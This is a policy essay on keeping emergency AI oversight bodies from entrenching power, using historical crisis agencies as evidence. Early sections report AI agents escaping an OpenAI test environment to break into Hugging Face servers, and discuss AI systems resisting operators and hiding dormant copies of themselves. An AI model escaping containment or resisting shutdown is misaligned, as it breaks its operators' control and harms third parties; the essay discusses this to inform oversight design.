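# Keeping emergency AI oversight bodies from becoming permanent concentrations of power

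## What is an emergency AI oversight body, and what would it mean for one to entrench itself?

An emergency AI oversight body is an organisation that a government creates, or gives special powers, to deal with a dangerous artificial intelligence system faster than ordinary government procedures allow. Its main tool is the emergency order, a legally binding instruction to suspend or restrict an AI model immediately. Such orders would mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which legislators often define by the amount of computation used to train them. Many bodies that governments created for past wars, shortages and financial panics outlived the crisis, or their powers did. Designers of an AI body face the same problem, with the added difficulty that AI could itself strengthen whoever controls it.

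The United States had no emergency AI oversight body in the autumn of 2026, though existing offices did parts of the job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office linked to the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers but has no authority to restrict them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can restrict a model, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that it is not mainly an evaluator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate the stop or when the system may run again.

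### Why hours might matter

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own) escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several server clusters by 12 July, but that OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July and the company traced the break-in to its agents a day later. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it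 came from.

The incident shows how far agents can get in a day or two, but it is weaker evidence that a government body would have helped. On 12 July nobody knew whose agents these were, so an official with full power to halt OpenAI's tests would have had no reason to use it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime (2025)* proposes that AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, much as American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment. The agency would then coordinate the response. Under that rule, OpenAI's 24 hours would have started on 19 or 20 July, at least eight days after the first intrusion.

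Perez's study of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm supports the same conclusion. Two language models classified the incidents, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for agentic systems and physical harms. In the technical cases, a new legal power does little unless someone also builds a technical way to stop the system.

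Still, an emergency body could fill a real gap. Perez finds that courts and agencies mostly order stops after an incident, and that they are least equipped for a catastrophic harm that moves faster than they do. Some harms would happen too fast for any official to respond. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, assigns accidental failures, such as swarms of agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, to automatic circuit-breakers like the trading halts on stock exchanges. For an AI system that deliberately resists its operators, the paper proposes a planned series of escalating measures that somebody with authority has to approve. These start with closer monitoring and isolation, and could end with shutting down networks or even power supplies. The case for an emergency body is strongest for these decisions, which are too disruptive to automate and perhaps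 too urgent for a court or a legislature.

### A new body, a new power, a declared emergency

People use "emergency powers" for at least three arrangements, and it helps to keep them apart, because ending one may leave the others standing.

A new body has its own staff, budget and head. It is visible, and a legislature can abolish it by name. It also has employees with careers to protect and, after a few years, outside clients.

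Several of the 2026 proposals would give a new power to an existing department rather than create a new organisation. Under a bill in Congress, reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model. A British amendment, covered by TechRound, would let a minister switch off AI systems or data centres. Because the department is permanent, no closing date forces anyone to ask whether the power is still needed. How much discretion officials have depends on how the law is drafted. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue an emergency order itself when going to court is impracticable, and the order lasts up to sixty days. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court.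 Perez describes both laws, which are about equally permanent but give officials very different amounts of discretion.

A declared state of emergency changes the rules for the government as a whole. *Emergency provisions*, from Constitute's database of the world's constitutions, describes it as an exceptional state, such as siege or martial law, that usually gives the government additional powers. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* explains that these provisions may allow a government to limit some rights, suspend some checks and balances to concentrate decisions in the central executive, and delay elections. These powers are not specific to AI, and an order against a single AI model does not require them.

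These arrangements can be combined. For example, a department may already hold a power that it can use only once an emergency is declared. The declaration is then the trigger, meaning the legally defined event or finding that allows officials to use emergency powers. China combines the arrangements differently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* treats the country's general emergency system, whose governing law covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery, as a foundation for handling AI catastrophes. From here on, "emergency body" means either a new organisation or an old department with new emergency powers, since both can entrench themselves.

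### What entrenchment means

The most useful general definition comes from constitutional law. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, say that entrenchment makes political change "more difficult than it otherwise would (or should) be". Whether change is harder than it *would* be is a question of fact, but whether it is harder than it *should* be depends on what one thinks a democracy ought to be able to undo. Most people approve, for example, of constitutions deliberately entrenching rights.

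Levinson and Sachs also distinguish formal entrenchment, through legal rules such as a supermajority requirement for repeal, from functional entrenchment, through politics. Their example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the American public pension programme. No legal barrier protects it from repeal, but it created defenders who fight off every attempt, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. Another functional method is to give decisions to an agency that is more insulated from political change than the legislature. This matters for emergency bodies because politics can make a body permanent even when its statute makes it temporary on paper.

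An emergency body is entrenched if the body, its powers or its leaders' control outlast the reason for them, or if those responsible for checking them cannot do so. Under the second condition, a body could be entrenched in its first month, during a genuine crisis, if nobody could overrule it.

An emergency body can entrench itself in four ways. The simplest is by outlasting the emergency. Suppose a legislature sets up an AI emergency office after a particular break-in, and ten years later the office is still citing that break-in in its orders. By then, firms that gained from restrictions on their rivals and contractors who test models for the office would have reasons to defend it, much as Social Security's beneficiaries have reasons to defend that program.

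An emergency body can also close and pass its legal powers to a ministry, along with its files and probably some of its staff. Anyone counting only abolished agencies would record this as a success, which is one reason to track the powers as well as the organisations.

A body's leaders can also escape control without any change in its formal position. They might be protected from dismissal, or they might have a monopoly on information. Such a monopoly is easy to imagine with AI, since few people outside the companies can judge whether a model is still dangerous. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and defunded in 1995. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that without something similar, members depend on industry lobbyists, the executive branch and a small circle of outside experts. A committee in that position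 would struggle to contest an official's statement that the danger continues.

Finally, the executive can take over a body whose founders wanted it independent. This became much easier in the United States on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. Members had for-cause protection, which meant the president could remove them only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court struck down that protection and overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported it. On the same day, a narrower ruling left a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in office while her case continues (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). An AI commission with power to order shutdowns looks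 much more like the trade commission than a central bank, so I would not expect for-cause protection for its members to survive a challenge.

Protecting an oversight body from takeover by the executive can make escape by its leaders easier. Protection from dismissal helps officials resist a president who wants a rival's model switched off, but it equally helps them resist a legislature that wants them gone. The justices disagreed over where the larger danger lies. Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried that presidents now control agencies to which Congress has also given legislative and judicial powers, and wanted those powers returned to Congress and the courts. Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the ruling itself gave the president unbridled authority.

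### When is the power concentrated?

An emergency AI oversight body could be permanent without being entrenched in a worrying way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, is permanent and holds a drastic emergency power. On 13 March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, it barred US operators from flying the aircraft and closed US airspace to it, effective immediately and before any finding of cause. The order had no end date, but it ended in November 2020, once the FAA had proof of a fix and had specified the repairs and other corrective steps that each aircraft needed before flying again.

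An emergency body is dangerous when it concentrates power. Four things contribute to that concentration: a wide scope of authority, few people holding it, weak review of what they do, and no practical way to remove them. The FAA's order covered one aircraft type, and the condition for lifting it was public. A body with authority over general-purpose models would affect every hospital, bank and ministry that uses them. Its scope would be wide from the start, so limiting its power would depend more on sharing authority among more people, reviewing their decisions closely, and having a practical way to remove them.

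Two of these features, broad power and tight control over its use, are worse together than apart. In an analysis of how AI could expand the American presidency, the Institute for Law & AI describes four mechanisms that widen what presidents can do. A fifth, the use of AI to apply presidential preferences to decisions across the executive branch, tightens their control over how it is done. The Institute calls this combination unprecedented. When a broad power is spread among many officials, some of them resist orders from above, and a narrow power does limited harm even when it is tightly controlled.

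In an interview summarised by Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, describes the far end of the range as extreme power concentration, in which a small group gains de facto control over global political and economic decisions. An emergency AI office is a long way from that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity (2026)* sensibly argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail.

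### The dilemma

Limits tight enough to prevent abuse may also stop an emergency oversight body from working. *The Digital Gorilla (2026)* states that distributed systems handle shocks poorly, so stability tends to come from centralised functions, but also that constitutions divide authority to prevent tyranny.

Time limits show the conflict most clearly. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must eliminate a threat before they relax containment, or they will be back where they started, and that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices. A power that expires on a fixed date could expire before those copies are gone. But an official who never wanted to give up the power could make the same argument, because nobody can easily prove that no copies remain.

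Evidence rules have a similar problem. The Atlantic Council wants the export-control bureau to act against a model only on a written finding by CAISI, which seems a modest and sensible check. It also warns that companies may stop disclosing information to CAISI if it can trigger enforcement, so the body with the strictest standard of proof would have the least evidence.

How people weigh these concerns depends partly on which failure seems more likely to them. *The Closing Window (2026)* is about governments losing the ability to restrain advanced AI altogether, which makes hesitation the greater risk. Asterisk's essay concedes that spreading authority beyond the executive can slow down good policy, but still argues for erring on that side. The developers want to guard against both failures. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a government that can block dangerous models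 and for limits on "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on AI Exponential* that legislation is often slow for good reasons, because governments have "grave powers".

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that crises shorten the time for decisions and weaken vetoes, which is why laws that were impossible a month earlier suddenly pass. They recommend that governments settle the trigger conditions and the democratic checks in advance. A legislature that waits for the crisis will find it much easier to get the votes for an emergency body than the time to work out how it should end.

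## Why do crisis powers tend to outlast the crisis?

The best-known account of the problem is the ratchet effect, described by the economic historian Robert Higgs in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which government grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to its earlier path. Higgs studied the American federal government as a whole. Researchers who counted individual agencies and states of emergency found a less regular pattern. Many crisis agencies close within a few years, and many countries return to normal quickly. The powers that do persist seem to do so mainly because a crisis makes it easy to pass a measure, and nothing comparable later makes it easy to repeal one.

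### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs graphed the ratchet by plotting the logarithm of an index of government size against time, so the line's slope is the government's growth rate. Lanke (2014) quotes the five stages from Higgs's book. In precrisis normality, government grows at its usual pace. During expansion, it grows rapidly as it takes on a war or a depression. At maturity, it has reached its full crisis size. During retrenchment, the danger has passed and government shrinks. In postcrisis normality, the usual growth resumes from a higher line than before.

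The ratchet effect is the difference between a government's size after a crisis and the size it would have reached on its earlier growth path. Suppose a government of size 100 grows by 2 percent a year, so that it would reach about 122 after ten years. If a war pushes it up to 200 and it falls back to 140 by the tenth year, the ratchet effect is 140 minus 122, or 18 points. The other 22 points of growth would have happened anyway. The size of the effect therefore depends on the 122 figure, which nobody can observe.

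According to the Independent Institute's summary of *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs argues that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to government's growth, partly through changes in ideology. *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, an essay on the History News Network, describes this change in particular people. It quotes a passage about educated Americans whose service in the Second World War gave them "a taste for power", and who took their wartime contacts and beliefs back to law offices and classrooms. The essay claims that this legacy is the most substantial part of the ratchet and that no econometrician could extract it from a statistical series. That may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because finding no ratchet in the spending figures would not disprove it.

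### How often do agencies close?

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to confirm the gloomy view that government bodies rarely close. Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 American federal organisations he traced from 1923, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973, after the Depression and a world war.

The political scientist David Lewis got nearly the opposite result. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's own manual to list the agencies that it had created since 1946, leaving out advisory, research and multilateral bodies, and followed each one to its end or to the close of 1997. Of 426 agencies, 251 had ended. (The article prints this as 62 percent, but it is 59, the figure that The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives.)

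Kaufman and Lewis disagree mostly because they counted different agencies. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 would appear in neither. He also looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer than elsewhere. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that many of the organisations he studied performed core state functions, and that he readily admitted the bias towards continuity. Lewis tracked each agency from its creation, so his data included the short-lived ones.

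Lewis also defined termination broadly. He counted an agency as terminated if it had lost its name, its location and its old set of functions, even when its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. Lewis says that the functions of terminated agencies usually move to another agency in this way. The 59 percent is therefore a termination rate for organisations, and the rate for their legal powers must be a good deal lower.

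Neither count isolates bodies that a government set up to deal with a crisis, but Boin and colleagues come closer. They followed 63 organisations from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when the New Deal was his answer to the Depression. Thirty percent lasted five years or less and 54 percent lasted no more than twelve, but 16 of the 63 still existed in 2007. The eight relief organisations, which dealt with acute poverty and unemployment, lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Boin and colleagues think they closed because the hardship eased. Democratic presidents and Congresses, whose party had created the 63 organisations, carried out 83 percent of all the closures.

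The survival curve for New Deal agencies drops steeply for about twenty years and then flattens. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that postwar agencies face the highest risk of termination about five years after they start work. Anyone who wants to close a crisis body should probably try within its first decade. Age itself may not protect the older agencies, though. Some New Deal survivors, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had permanent work to do.

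### What happens after a state of emergency?

Counts of agencies miss emergency powers that governments use without creating a new organisation. Two economists, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, have studied these powers across countries, mainly through the emergency provisions in national constitutions. Their book *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 were in one at the beginning of May 2020. To compare constitutions, the book's chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* builds an index from six questions: what justifies an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that officials act lawfully, who exercises the powers, and what those powers are.

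Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, measured how long countries took to return to their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties after 850 emergencies. A fair share returned very quickly, others took a long time, and some may never have returned in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more additional power during emergencies.

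This is a correlation, and countries that write strong executives into their constitutions may differ in other ways that slow their recovery. Bjørnskov and Voigt also consider only constitutions, not ordinary statutes, because a government can change statutes quickly in an emergency. Most of the AI powers now under discussion would be statutory. A country could also regain its old civil-liberties score while an emergency statute remained law.

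Some governments break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful, including emergencies that ran past the constitution's maximum term. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. However, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. It also found that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk and, more surprisingly, that a better rule of law did too.

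Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found in *Emergencies* that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when declaring one is easier, though this doesn't hold after political turmoil. They also found that basic human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their extreme case is the Dominican Republic in 1930, where a hurricane struck shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president. He used it to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and stayed in control for decades.

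### Is there a ratchet at all?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the ratchet theory, which holds that each power conceded in an emergency becomes permanent, is wrong. They have to answer it because they defend judicial deference to the executive during emergencies. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they argue that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers rise and then stops them from falling. They add that the theory makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of people who consent to emergency measures. People who could see that a power would never come back would have little reason to hand it over. They also doubt that a ratchet would necessarily be bad.

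Posner and Vermeule also think long-term changes in technology and population are a more plausible cause of the growth of executive power than recurrent emergencies, and they point out that individual rights may have expanded over the same period. The Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*, a review of their later work, adds two points in their favor. Courts began striking down the Bush administration's detention practices within five years of the attacks of 11 September 2001. And Abraham Lincoln, defending military arrests in the Civil War, thought Americans were no more likely to keep them in peacetime than a patient is to keep taking emetics after recovering.

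The rapid recoveries in Bjørnskov and Voigt's data are evidence against a universal ratchet. Higgs's argument is weakest against the rival explanation, long-term trends, because government might have grown faster in the twentieth century even without a crisis. In the example above, the path without a war might have led to 140. But long-term trends cannot explain why countries that give the executive more emergency power take longer to recover. The evidence fits a ratchet that operates only under some conditions.

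Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, credit American crises with emancipation, Social Security, labour regulation and votes for women. These examples are a fair reply to people who count every lasting change made in a crisis as a loss, but they are a weaker defence of powers that survive only because nobody got round to ending them. Still, a rule requiring a second vote on every crisis measure could have killed some of these reforms too.

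On the missing mechanism, the 2004 article undermines the 2003 one. Posner and Vermeule accept that an emergency lets officials enact measures that the public would previously have refused. They also remark that "it is always hard to change the status quo". If both are true, an emergency measure passes while change is easy and then becomes part of a status quo that is hard to change. This can happen without anyone being irrational, because the legislators who consent in the crisis are often not the ones who would have to agree on repeal. The mechanism would preserve good measures as well as bad ones, but it would mostly preserve shifts of power to the executive, because emergencies usually produce them.

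### What keeps a power alive?

The best-supported explanation is that crisis powers last until someone acts to end them. In the 1970s a US Senate committee found 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president emergency powers, and four obsolete proclamations of emergency still in effect, according to an article republished by Bunk, a history website. The proclamations had stayed in force because nobody revoked them, and nobody had to defend keeping them.

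Lewis's figures show the same thing for agencies. The risk of termination was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when the parties divided them, because under divided government an agency's defenders are more likely to control one branch. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by the executive, which a president can often abolish alone. Carpenter and Lewis also found that divided government protects agencies, and that high deficits do too, although one might expect governments to close agencies to save money.

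The New Deal evidence is weaker. Organisations created by law lasted 37 years on average, compared with eight and a half for those created by executive or departmental order, but the difference was not statistically significant once Boin and colleagues controlled for other factors. They also did not detect an effect of sunset clauses, which end a body on a set date unless the legislature renews it, though only 11 of the 63 organisations had one. In Lewis's larger sample, agencies designed to be temporary faced more than three times the risk of termination that other agencies did.

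The next best supported cause is that agencies have organised defenders. Staff, contractors and clients each stand to lose a lot if a body closes, while each person who pays for it loses only a little if it stays open. Lewis describes how the coalition that created an agency keeps promoting it and seeking bigger budgets for it, and how agencies with a statutory basis cultivate legislators on the committees that authorise and fund them. Allies in Congress seem to matter more than size. Lewis expected larger agencies to be less likely to be closed, but having a separate budget line, one of his measures of size, did not reliably protect them, and budget size made no detectable difference.

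The relief organisations had a great many clients but closed anyway, because the clients' need for them faded as the Depression eased. This suggests that client groups protect a crisis body mainly when their interest in it outlasts the crisis. A company that profits from restrictions on its competitors has that kind of interest.

Officials' control of information is a plausible reason that crisis powers persist, but the evidence for it is indirect. Anyone who wants to end a power has to argue that the danger has passed, and the officials who hold the power usually hold most of the evidence. Posner and Vermeule say that courts defer in emergencies partly because they believe the executive knows more about the threat. That reason still applies after the threat has passed, because the executive will also know more about whether it is over. Governments sometimes weaken other sources of information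 as well. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments reduce media freedom after terrorist attacks even where the constitution guarantees it. This evidence does not show that better-informed officials kept a particular power longer than they otherwise would have.

Officials can also keep an emergency power by applying it to a new danger. President Richard Nixon declared one national emergency over a postal strike and another over the balance of payments, and used the second to impose tariffs. Broad legal grounds for declaring an emergency make this easy, because the old law already covers the new problem. Constitutions have broadened these grounds. In 1950, 7 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions listed a national disaster, and by 2017, 38 percent did. There is less evidence that organisations survive by taking on new missions. Boin and colleagues suspect that some New Deal bodies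 did, but they did not test this.

Fear of blame is the explanation with the least direct evidence, although most people who have worked in an office will recognise it. If an official lifts a restriction and a disaster follows, the inquiry will name that official, whereas people harmed by a restriction kept for a year too long may never know it. So even an official who thinks the danger has almost certainly passed has reason to wait.

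The pandemic findings are consistent with officials keeping restrictions because they fear blame, since democratic leaders must face voters. But Bjørnskov and Voigt did not measure blame, and neither did Lewis or Boin and colleagues. Where officials do fear blame, a published condition for ending a restriction probably helps, because the official who lifts it can point to the condition, as the Federal Aviation Administration could when it lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX.

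## Which crisis bodies closed, and what closed them?

Wartime agencies rarely had an ending condition as clear as the one for the Boeing 737 MAX grounding. The laws behind them mostly ran for the length of "the war", which could end when the fighting stopped, when the enemy formally surrendered, or when a peace treaty took effect years later. The War Industries Board, the Office of Price Administration, and the Office of Censorship still closed, as did the Resolution Trust Corporation, which handled failed lenders in the 1990s. A fifth American crisis body, the Office of Strategic Services, closed in 1945, but the CIA took up its work two years later.

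### The War Industries Board

The War Industries Board steered American industry in the First World War. The Council of National Defense, a committee of cabinet secretaries that Congress had set up in 1916, created it on 28 July 1917 to replace a weaker munitions board. Congress never passed a law creating the board itself. According to the National Archives' *Records of the War Industries Board*, it became an independent agency by executive order on 28 May 1918. Eight days earlier, President Woodrow Wilson had gained the power to reorganise the government for the duration of the war.

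The board cleared government orders, decided which goods industry should produce and deliver first, and supervised the Allies' buying in the United States. It set raw material prices by agreement with producers, who knew that the president could seize a plant. Its divisions were organized by industry, including steel, chemicals, leather, and textiles and rubber. Many senior officials were businessmen on loan at a nominal salary, and the chairman, Bernard Baruch, came from Wall Street.

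These men had careers to go back to, so they had little reason to defend the board once the fighting stopped. But this also created a risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. An official who ranked steel orders in the spring might be selling steel again by winter, which is one reason Congress later investigated war contracts.

The armistice came on 11 November 1918, and Wilson abolished the War Industries Board on 31 December. At the start of December he had told Congress that the government lifted its controls on industry as soon as it knew of the armistice. A small staff finished winding up the board's affairs on 22 July 1919.

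The board closed because Wilson wanted it closed and its staff did not resist. The law did not require it to close so quickly. Wilson's reorganisation power lasted until six months after the proclamation of a peace treaty, unless he chose an earlier date, and the United States did not formally make peace with Germany until 1921. A president who wanted to keep directing industry could probably have kept the board for two more years without asking Congress.

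The council that had created the board stopped work in 1921, but the law establishing it remained in force. On 29 May 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt revived the council's advisory commission. Two of the commission's divisions, for price stabilisation and consumer protection, soon grew into the Office of Price Administration. This was a useful head start in 1940, but it also shows that a later president can rebuild a closed body without a vote in Congress if its legal foundation is left in place.

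### The Office of Price Administration

Roosevelt established the Office of Price Administration (OPA) by executive order on 28 August 1941, and Congress made it an independent agency with the Emergency Price Control Act of 30 January 1942. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Price Administration*, the OPA set maximum prices for most commodities and maximum rents in areas with defence industries, rationed scarce essentials, and authorised subsidies to their producers.

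Few federal agencies have reached as far into ordinary life as the Office of Price Administration (OPA). It had its own investigators, and its hearing commissioners could issue suspension orders against businesses that broke its rules. A special Emergency Court of Appeals heard challenges to its regulations. Eight regional offices, and a ninth for the territories, supervised local price and rationing boards. The boards drew on volunteers who, like Baruch's businessmen, would go home when the work ended.

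Unlike the War Industries Board, OPA depended on a law with a sunset clause. The Emergency Price Control Act was to expire on 30 June 1943, or sooner if the president or both houses of Congress declared it unnecessary. Congress extended it three times, the last time to 30 June 1946. By then the war had been over for ten months, and manufacturers, farmers and retailers were campaigning hard against price ceilings.

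Congress passed another extension that June, with amendments that would have raised many price ceilings. President Harry Truman vetoed it on 29 June because he thought it would cause the inflation it was supposed to prevent, and the controls lapsed the next day. Most of Congress had voted for weaker controls and Truman wanted strong ones, but because the law had an expiry date, their disagreement left none in place.

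Consumer prices rose by nearly 6 percent between June and July. Some of that increase would have come whenever the controls ended, because wartime ceilings had held back years of demand. Some of it reflected prices buyers were already paying on the black market. Still, the lapse squeezed a large adjustment into a few weeks and gave nobody time to prepare.

The Price Control Extension Act of 25 July restored the controls for a year in a weaker form and created a small independent agency, the Price Decontrol Board. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Price Decontrol Board*, the board decided whether controls should return after 20 August on grain, livestock, milk, cottonseed and soybeans, and on foods made from them. It also heard appeals when OPA's administrator refused a petition to decontrol another commodity.

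Both tasks took decisions away from the officials whose jobs depended on the controls. The listed foods were now free of ceilings by default, and somebody had to make a case for bringing the ceilings back. For other goods, OPA no longer made the final decision on whether its restrictions were still necessary. An AI emergency law could easily copy the appeal procedure, which needs only a separate panel that can overrule a refusal to lift an order.

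OPA closed despite the new law. The Decontrol Board restored ceilings on meat, and farmers responded by keeping cattle off the market until many butchers had nothing to sell. Truman freed meat prices in mid-October. In November, days after his party lost both houses of Congress, he ended almost all the remaining controls. On 12 December he moved OPA into a new Office of Temporary Controls, whose administrator ordered OPA's liquidation, effective 29 May 1947.

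Several of OPA's powers continued after it closed. The Department of Agriculture took over sugar rationing and rice prices, the Justice Department took the lawsuits against violators, and the Office of the Housing Expediter took rent control. Food subsidies went to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a crisis lender that Congress had created in 1932 to rescue banks during the Depression and that was still operating after the Depression ended.

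Rent control lasted longest. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* shows that it passed to another agency, the Office of Rent Stabilization, when the Housing Expediter's office closed in July 1951. Housing was scarce for years after the war, so tenants still needed protection after shoppers had stopped caring about most other price ceilings. The Korean War also brought back general price controls, under a new Office of Price Stabilization.

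### The Office of Censorship

The Office of Censorship closed faster than any other large wartime agency, and its director was largely responsible for closing it. Congress authorised censorship in the First War Powers Act of 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt created the office the next day. The National Archives' *Civilian Agency Records RG 216* quotes Roosevelt's order, which let the director censor international communications in "his absolute discretion".

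The office monitored mail, cables and telephone calls that crossed the border, with or without the consent of the people communicating. It also gave newspapers and radio stations inside the country a code of subjects to avoid. Journalists applied the code themselves, and it carried no legal penalties of its own.

Reading the mail made the office a large surveillance agency. By August 1945 its watch list held 16,117 names, many of them added at the request of other agencies. The office supplied intercepted material to the State, War, Navy, Treasury and Justice departments, among others. In September 1944 the head of the Foreign Economic Administration asked it to broaden its activities to find evidence of German assets hidden in neutral countries. By the new year, censors had received written instructions on what to look for.

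The office had satisfied clients inside the government and a new mission that would still be useful after Germany's defeat. Agencies usually survive under these conditions, but the office's director did not want it to continue.

Byron Price had been executive editor of the Associated Press, and he disliked the power he held. The historian Sweeney describes in *Secrets of Victory* how Price asked the attorney general in 1942, as a formality, whether he could censor small radiotelegraph companies, and learned that he could control every commercial radio station in the country. Price left the stations to follow the voluntary code. Late in 1943 he also defeated an army general's attempt to put domestic censorship under military control.

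Price's record had flaws. He dismissed two men without announcing the decision or giving reasons, and Drew Pearson was the only commentator he required to submit scripts before broadcast. Sweeney also says public support for the war was perhaps the most important reason voluntary censorship worked. A longer or less successful war would have tested the system much harder.

Price began planning the office's closure well in advance. He got the Censorship Policy Board, the committee above him, to agree that the office should close as soon as possible after the war. In June 1945 he asked Truman to approve ending press censorship on the day of Japan's defeat. His staff then wrote instructions for every postal and cable station on how to stop work and store its papers. They mailed these instructions, which Price called the "V-J Book", in early August. Price publicly promised that press and radio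 censorship would end one hour after Truman announced victory.

Japan stopped fighting in mid-August, but its formal surrender was still about two weeks away, which gave any official who wanted to keep the office running a respectable reason to wait. Price instead telephoned the White House and asked for the president's signature immediately. The Timaru Herald's *News Censorship* (1945), a New Zealand newspaper's report from Washington, confirms that both the press code and the censorship of international communications ended on 15 August.

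The army and the White House asked Byron Price, director of the US Office of Censorship, whether he would have journalists keep censoring themselves about the atomic bomb after the office closed. He refused, explaining in a letter that he wanted to end censorship once its harm began to outweigh its military benefit. Atomic secrecy continued anyway, by law, under the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress created in 1946.

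In *Termination of the Office of Censorship*, Truman (1945) abolished the policy board on 28 September and let the office continue until 15 November for liquidation only. Any staff, money and property left on that date went to the Treasury, so a slow liquidation could not keep the office open.

The office had no successor, but the government kept its knowledge of how to run one. Price gave Truman a 25-page plan for a future war, and CIA's *Censorship Planning*, a declassified post-war paper, covers the legal authority, staffing and organisation of any new office, along with how to end censorship afterwards. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy telephoned Price, then 71, and asked him to take the job again if war broke out. Having written plans and being able to call on Price gave the government much of the readiness that a standing agency would have provided.

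The National Archives' *Records of the Office of Censorship*, a guide compiled in 1995, lists nearly all the office's intelligence and security records as sealed unless the president gives permission. Historians can study the press censors' work, but they have less evidence on the larger programme of reading private mail, so that part of the office's history is still hard to check.

Price told Truman, as TIME reported, that nobody "who does not dislike censorship" should be allowed to practise it. A law cannot require an official to dislike power, but it can come closer by drawing the head of an emergency body from a profession that the body's powers would hurt, and by making it likely that he or she will return there. Price also did not have to persuade anyone that the danger had passed, because everyone could see that Japan had surrendered. The head of an AI body would have no comparable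 event to mark the end of the emergency.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation

The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) is the only one of the five that closed on a date set in its statute. Congress created it in August 1989, when hundreds of savings and loan associations, deposit-taking lenders that mainly financed house purchases, had failed and their federal deposit insurer was insolvent. The RTC took control of the failed institutions, protected their insured depositors and sold their remaining assets, including a great deal of unwanted property. It relied heavily on private contractors and on staff from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

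The RTC's task was finite only because Congress kept a limit on which failures the RTC could take. The 1989 law gave it institutions that failed before August 1992. When failures continued, Congress extended that cut-off twice, eventually to the middle of 1995. Without a cut-off, each new failure would have been a reason to stay open. The RTC dealt with 747 institutions in total.

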